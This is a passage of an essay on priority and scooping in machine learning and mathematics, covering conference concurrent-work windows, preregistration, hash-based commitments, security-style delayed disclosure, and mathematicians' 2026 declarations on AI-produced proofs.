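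A six-month window of scoop protection in machine learning would need a defense against copying. As Corn points out, research is always easier once you know the answer. *PLOS Biology* favors studies that were nearly complete before the scoop, and its *Journal Information* requires the second paper to be at least as rigorous as the first and rules out "preliminary placeholder studies". A biologist who starts from nothing would struggle to meet that standard in six months, but a machine learning team that reads a rival's preprint may be able to reproduce the result in a week. The window would therefore let in many copies unless authors could prove when they had their result.

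### Concurrent work at machine learning conferences

Machine learning conferences give authors more limited protection by telling reviewers not to hold very recent papers against a submission. ICLR's reviewer guide for its 2024 conference treated papers published in the four months before the deadline as contemporaneous, so authors did not have to compare their work with them. NeurIPS used two months that year. These rules protect authors from rejection for failing to discuss or beat a paper they may never have seen, but do not give them equal credit for the idea.

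Because these windows end at the conference's deadline, the protection depends partly on luck. Suppose a conference has a deadline of 28 September and a four-month window. Reviewers should overlook a rival's paper that came out on 1 June, but if it came out on 1 May, they may reject a team's paper as unoriginal, even if the team finished in early May and had no suitable conference to submit to sooner. Counting six months from the rival's publication, as PLOS does, would protect the team in both cases.

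Reviewers also have to follow the rule. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents its arguments as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One of them, Socart, complains that reviewers in language processing seem to ignore a three-month rule, presumably because they don't want to slow down a fast field. He offers no data, but some reviewers told Foster and colleagues that they penalized papers for overlooking preprints, which gives his complaint some support.

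A reviewing rule, even if every reviewer obeyed it, would protect only a paper's chance of acceptance. Researchers across the field who had already seen the first preprint could still cite it alone, so a student who fears losing recognition for an idea would have reason to post early.

### Registering a plan before the experiment

Preregistration means posting a dated public record of a study's hypotheses, design and planned analysis before running the study. In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed a version for language processing in which reviewers also assess the plan and can accept the study before anyone knows the results. They hoped this would discourage flag-planting, since an author whose paper has already been accepted gains less by rushing the experiments.

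Socart objects that preregistration just moves flag-planting to an earlier stage. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same idea and both fear being scooped. Ann runs the experiments as fast as she can, while Bob registers a plan. Bob claims the idea first and with much less work, which may discourage Ann from continuing. He might never do the experiments himself. Writing a plan is so much easier than finishing a study that people could claim far more ideas than they do now.

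If researchers could use each other's registered plans, a laboratory with more computing power could take one and finish before the person who registered it, so people who are protective of their ideas would stop registering. Zeny suggests letting two researchers register the same study. According to Socart, this amounts to treating all work from the previous one or two years as concurrent, and reviewers already disregard work from the previous three months. Keeping plans private would stop others from taking them, but Søgaard and colleagues note that two groups could then unknowingly duplicate each other's work.

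Machine learning has had too little practical experience with preregistration to settle the argument. Workshops at a computer vision conference in 2019 and at NeurIPS in 2021 invited preregistered papers, but as of 2023, Søgaard and colleagues saw no sign that the workshops had changed how the field works. Preregistration also suits some research poorly. A team that trains a larger model to see what it can do has no hypothesis to register, and many capability advances come about this way.

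A public plan for dangerous work would also tell rivals where a team thinks the next advance lies, months before there is any result, and the Navier–Stokes episode showed how much a well-equipped company can do with a hint. But early review could also prevent harm. Søgaard and colleagues point out that conferences normally review ethics after the research is finished, when the review can't change the experiment's design or stop researchers from posting a preprint. They propose reserving preregistration for high-risk research and combining it with ethics review, so that reviewers consider the dangers before the work begins. Researchers would need approval to start, and a conference could reject high-risk confirmatory work that had skipped this step. The paper's main examples are legal and medical systems, where a false result could hurt someone, but the same procedure could cover research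 that attackers might use. It would work only if the reviewers could keep the plan confidential.

### A date without disclosure

Scientists have long looked for ways to prove they had a result without saying what it was. In the summer of 1610, Galileo saw through his telescope that Saturn seemed to have a companion on either side. He sent the astronomer Johannes Kepler and others 37 scrambled letters, and later revealed that they spelled *Altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi*, "I have observed that the highest planet is threefold".

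The method hid the discovery well enough but was weak as proof. Kepler tried to solve the puzzle and arrived at *Salve umbistineum geminatum Martia proles*, which he took to mean that Mars has two moons. His sentence uses the same 37 letters as the puzzle (counting *u* and *v* as one letter, as usual in Latin). If someone else had found two moons around Mars that autumn, Galileo could have produced Kepler's solution and claimed to have seen them first.

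The French Academy of Sciences provided a more reliable method. Since the eighteenth century, it has accepted sealed notes, which it dates on arrival and keeps closed until the author asks to have them opened. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier deposited one on 1 November 1772, reporting that sulfur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn. This let him do more experiments without losing his evidence of priority before he had the Academy open the note six months later, in May 1773.

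A sealed note can also protect a claim without benefiting its author. In February 1940, the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, a soldier in the French army, sent the Academy a notebook on random motion. He died that June. According to a 2002 study by the mathematicians Bernard Bru and Marc Yor, the Academy opened the note only in 2000 and found that Doeblin had anticipated parts of a theory that Kiyosi Itô developed independently in the 1940s. By then, mathematicians had called the subject Itô calculus for decades.

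Researchers can now do the same thing without an academy by using a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. The standard function SHA-256, for example, turns the text "abc" into a 64-character string starting with ba7816bf. Changing one letter of the file gives an unrelated string. A researcher can use the function to commit to a result in five steps.

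1. She puts the full result into a file *m*, including the proof or method, the code and her name.
2. Her computer chooses a random number *r* with 256 binary digits.
3. She calculates *c* = SHA-256(*r* followed by *m*) and posts *c* in a public place that records the date.
4. She improves the paper, warns the people at risk or waits for a safety review, while *m* and *r* stay secret.
5. She publishes *m* and *r*. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that it gives *c*, which shows that she had exactly this file on the day she posted the string.

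The random number *r* keeps rivals from guessing what the file says. If the file contained only the sentence "The unique games conjecture is true", a rival could run a million likely sentences through SHA-256 in about a second and check whether any of them gave *c*. With *r* in front, the rival would also have to guess *r*, which has 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible values.

The commitment also prevents the researcher from claiming a different discovery later, as Galileo could have done, because she would need a second file that gives the same *c*. With the best published methods, finding any two files that match takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

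She could still cheat by making many commitments and revealing only the correct one, for example by posting one string for "the conjecture is true" and another for "the conjecture is false". This is the same trick as testing 27 models and publishing only the best score. Colleagues can prevent it by counting only commitments to a complete result, such as a proof that Lean accepts or a method that others can run, because preparing a hundred working methods in advance is much harder than preparing a hundred sentences. A commitment also can't prove that she did the work herself, since someone who had stolen a draft could commit to it.

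Where she posts the string also matters, because people will speculate about what is behind a hash on a well-known laboratory's own website. Such rumors set off the race for Navier–Stokes. A timestamping service can avoid this by combining many customers' strings into one. In 1995, the company Surety began printing such a combined string in the classified pages of *The New York Times*, where nobody could change the date afterwards or see who its customers were.

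The main weakness of a commitment is that it proves a researcher had a result but doesn't oblige her colleagues to give her credit for it. If Fei, Minzer and Wang had posted a hash of their proof about 4-to-1 games in April 2026, they could have polished the paper until October and still proved that they hadn't copied anyone. But OpenAI would have published first, and under the usual custom, many people would have called it OpenAI's result. The three were probably right not to rely on their colleagues to credit them anyway.

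That custom is reasonable because the priority rule rewards disclosure, and posting a hash discloses nothing. If the earlier hash always secured priority, people could reserve discoveries for years, and a rival who did the work and published it would get no reward. The early date should count only if full publication follows within a fixed time, such as the six months PLOS allows. If a rival published during that time, both teams could count as first. Authors in the timing model wait much longer when they lose little by being scooped, so the change would matter a good deal if researchers trusted it.

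Machine learning conferences could start to establish priority with records they already have, since they keep a dated copy of every submission. If a conference printed the submission date on accepted papers and the field treated it as equal to a preprint date, authors could keep their papers off arXiv during review without giving up their claim to priority. They would still lose early readers, and authors whose papers were rejected would need some way to keep their original submission date.

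### Credit for restraint

In a staged release, a team publishes its paper first and the model in steps. The team loses little priority this way, as GPT-2's release showed. A team loses more by holding back when the dangerous part is the method itself, because a paper that omits its method may not count as a full claim.

In 2021, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and civil-society groups, published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which makes six recommendations. It asks individual researchers to report more about the possible consequences of their work and to make discussing them a normal part of research. It asks research leaders to review those consequences earlier in a project and to commend researchers who identify bad ones. It asks conferences and journals to add such consequences to their reviewing criteria and to set up a separate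 process for evaluating papers by risk.

Of the six recommendations, the request to commend researchers who point out dangers comes closest to offering credit for restraint. But kind words would be enough to satisfy it, and they won't help someone who is looking for a job after a rival has published first. None of the six would make up for being scooped during a review. If the field gave prizes for not publishing, people would have a reason to exaggerate how dangerous their work was. To judge whether restraint deserves credit, somebody would have to see what the researcher withheld.

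As part of its reviewing, NeurIPS applies a code of ethics that covers the broader social and environmental impact of submitted research. But a conference can apply such a code only to finished, submitted papers, and many of those are already on arXiv when reviewers read them.

Computer security has the most developed system for crediting researchers who delay publication. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program normally tells the maker privately and waits for a repair. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws, gives makers 90 days. If they release a repair in that time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install it. The maker names the researcher when it announces the flaw, and many companies also pay a reward.

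This works because credit depends on when the researcher told the maker. If two people find the same flaw, the maker normally pays whoever reported it first, even though the public doesn't know about it yet. Researchers still compete to be first, but to warn the people who can fix the problem. The private report establishes the date of the discovery claim without making the flaw public, and the maker recognizes that date. The system fails when a maker ignores reports or delays the repair, which the 90-day limit is meant to prevent.

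Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced each flaw it reports within about a week of reporting it, giving the maker, the product and the date but no details of the flaw. It hoped this would help other companies that build on the same software prepare. Giving an early warning and releasing details later might also suit AI capabilities, though such hints have become riskier now that agents can act on them.

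In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that AI researchers had borrowed too much from computer security's approach to disclosure. In their account, whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on whether the attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether a good defense exists and can spread quickly. Disclosing a software flaw often favors defenders, because the maker can usually write a fix and send it to millions of computers. Misuse of AI often exploits people and institutions, whose weaknesses are much harder to fix. If researchers publish a better way to imitate voices, for example, no company can send out an update that stops people from trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

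Shevlane and Dafoe did not conclude that AI researchers should publish less in general. Some weaknesses of AI systems have an owner who can fix them. For example, a researcher who finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards can report it to the company that runs the chatbot. For an advance with no such owner, a 90-day wait accomplishes little unless somebody uses the time to prepare a defense, so the first question about a delay is who would do what during it.

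Anthropic's cryptography results of 2026 fall somewhere between these two situations. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which the company published on 28 July, describes an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview found while working with one researcher. The attack effectively halves the strength of the keys in HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was a candidate for a US standard. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. The quick withdrawal suggests that they had advance notice, but they knew the method well and might have confirmed a clear attack within a day. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so no user needed time to replace it.

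On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the family of methods behind new US standards meant to resist quantum computers. The Record reported that one paper describes an attack and the other three support the security of certain lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack does not break the US standards, though it expects the attack to improve. The panel's assessment is dated November, so it is much more likely that the panel saw the papers in advance than that it finished its work within hours of publication. The US standards agency, NIST, announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. NIST could have started its assessment after the papers were published.

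If the panel did see the papers early, the public got the news together with an expert judgment of how worried to be, and Anthropic lost no credit by arranging the early access. But both attacks were fairly easy cases, because neither put a system in use at immediate risk. A working attack on a widely used encryption standard would be much harder to handle. Replacing a standard takes years, so 90 days would not be enough, and an attacker who had stored encrypted messages could read them whenever the method came out. Anthropic also had a model to advertise, so its behavior reveals little about whether an individual researcher would have waited.

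### The mathematicians' declarations

Mathematicians have tried to change norms by public statement. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany et al., 2026) appeared on 2 June, three months before the Navier–Stokes announcements. A working group of 16 developed it over eight months with comments from other mathematicians, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. One of its complaints is that companies announce results through press releases and blog posts on "market timelines", often without a paper that others could evaluate.

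The group asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, to find and cite the work a result depends on, and to take full responsibility for its correctness. It suggests that keeping to these values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results", and that researchers should withdraw from harmful work if necessary. It also says professional organizations should insist on peer-reviewed publication, with press releases and blog posts serving only as supplements. The group asks companies that work with mathematicians to meet the standards mathematicians set for each other, and to let employees speak openly about company policy. It acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognized role in corporate decisions.

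The second declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, came three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof. Tao (2026) posted it on behalf of 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They argue that solving problems is a means to understanding, and that companies lose sight of this when they treat famous problems as benchmarks. They write that solutions are often rushed out, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. They say that mathematicians, companies and society must address these issues urgently, and that the profession will have to adapt. They propose no specific rules for companies or researchers, such as a waiting period or a standard for announcements.

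Tao regretted that the medallists hadn't had time to consult as widely as the Leiden group, but said the situation was too urgent to wait. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, notes that Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. That record probably makes his signature more persuasive to the companies than a longtime critic's.

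Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) says that perhaps his main reason is that the letter treats problem-solving as only a tool. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both people who seek understanding in order to solve problems and people who solve problems in order to understand, and he doesn't want to tell the problem-solvers, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. He mostly asks his colleagues to avoid splitting into bitter camps. He says that OpenAI has never paid him, although it has given him early access to some models and free use of others.

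The disagreement over whether the goal is to understand a problem or to solve it affects how a field should assign credit. If the goal is understanding, the most recognition should go to whoever explains a proof or discovers the idea that made it possible, and researchers gain little by racing to announce the answer. If solving the problem is itself the achievement, it is reasonable to honor whoever did it first, and researchers will keep racing to do so.

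In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, says he thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". He grants that AI disrupts a system which gives prizes and prestige to the first person to solve a hard problem, and compares this to what satellite navigation did to the skill of finding longitude. He argues that if machines can solve celebrated problems, those problems were not as difficult as we thought. He asks mathematicians to be curious about what comes next and to build on machine-made proofs that a computer has checked, but he asks nothing of AI companies, including his employer.

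If Nguyen is right, the incentive may weaken without any new rule, because people will compete less to be first with a proof that anyone can get from a machine overnight. But this would apply to individuals more than to companies, which can still win customers by showing that their model was the first to do something. In the meantime, the race could get worse as mathematicians hurry to solve problems while doing so still earns credit.

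The other response in Proofs and Prompts is by M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich. He finds it naive to complain that corporations don't share the goals of mathematicians. Universities and journals spent decades rewarding people for the number of results they published, he writes, and it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing them. He thinks 25 Fields medallists missed a chance to press the community to change its own reward system. His criticism is persuasive as far as individuals are concerned. Mathematicians control hiring, prizes and journals, so they could decide now to honor earlier contributors and dated commitments, but they have much less influence over when a company holds a press call.

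More than 7,000 people signed the medallists' declaration within a week. Such criticism may partly explain why OpenAI consulted independent mathematicians before its October release, but some of the papers in that release contained errors, which suggests that the criticism affected the process more than the quality of the results.

### The case for leaving the incentive alone

Socart also defends fast publication. He says it has led to rapid replication in language processing, while slow projects can become "too big to fail", leaving researchers who have spent years on an idea reluctant to see that it is wrong. Søgaard and colleagues add that mistakes in an open field usually do little harm, because others correct them quickly. If so, a rule that delayed every paper by six months to make a few of them more careful would do more harm than good. This argument is strong for most of machine learning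 but much weaker for methods that attackers can use, which are most dangerous when the paper is correct.

Fast disclosure can also protect people with little power. A preprint costs nothing to post, and a student doesn't need a famous supervisor or a friendly editor to get a date on it. EMBO quotes Paul Ginsparg, the founder of arXiv, as saying that scooping "can't happen" in physics, because physicists accept an arXiv posting as a dated claim to priority. That holds for researchers who have posted, but it gives anyone still working a reason to post sooner. Still, critics of the ACL's anonymity period had a point when they said it hurt junior researchers most. Any scheme that replaces the preprint with a private date depends on other people accepting that date, and a committee might believe a professor more readily than a student.

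The public also learns things from a race that it might not learn otherwise, such as the existence of the unreleased model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. If researchers and companies no longer gained anything by announcing results first, some of them would probably be more careful, and others would tell the public less. A measure that rewards waiting is therefore safer if it also sets a date by which the result must be made public, as the 90-day rule does in computer security.

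Weakening the reward for publishing first is a clumsy way to deal with a few dangerous papers, because it affects everyone. Most machine learning results could be published immediately without harm, and their authors and readers would lose by waiting. Scoop protection and honored commitments avoid much of this loss because they let researchers wait without forcing them to. A mandatory delay doesn't avoid it, and would require a way to identify the papers that warrant delay before their authors post them.
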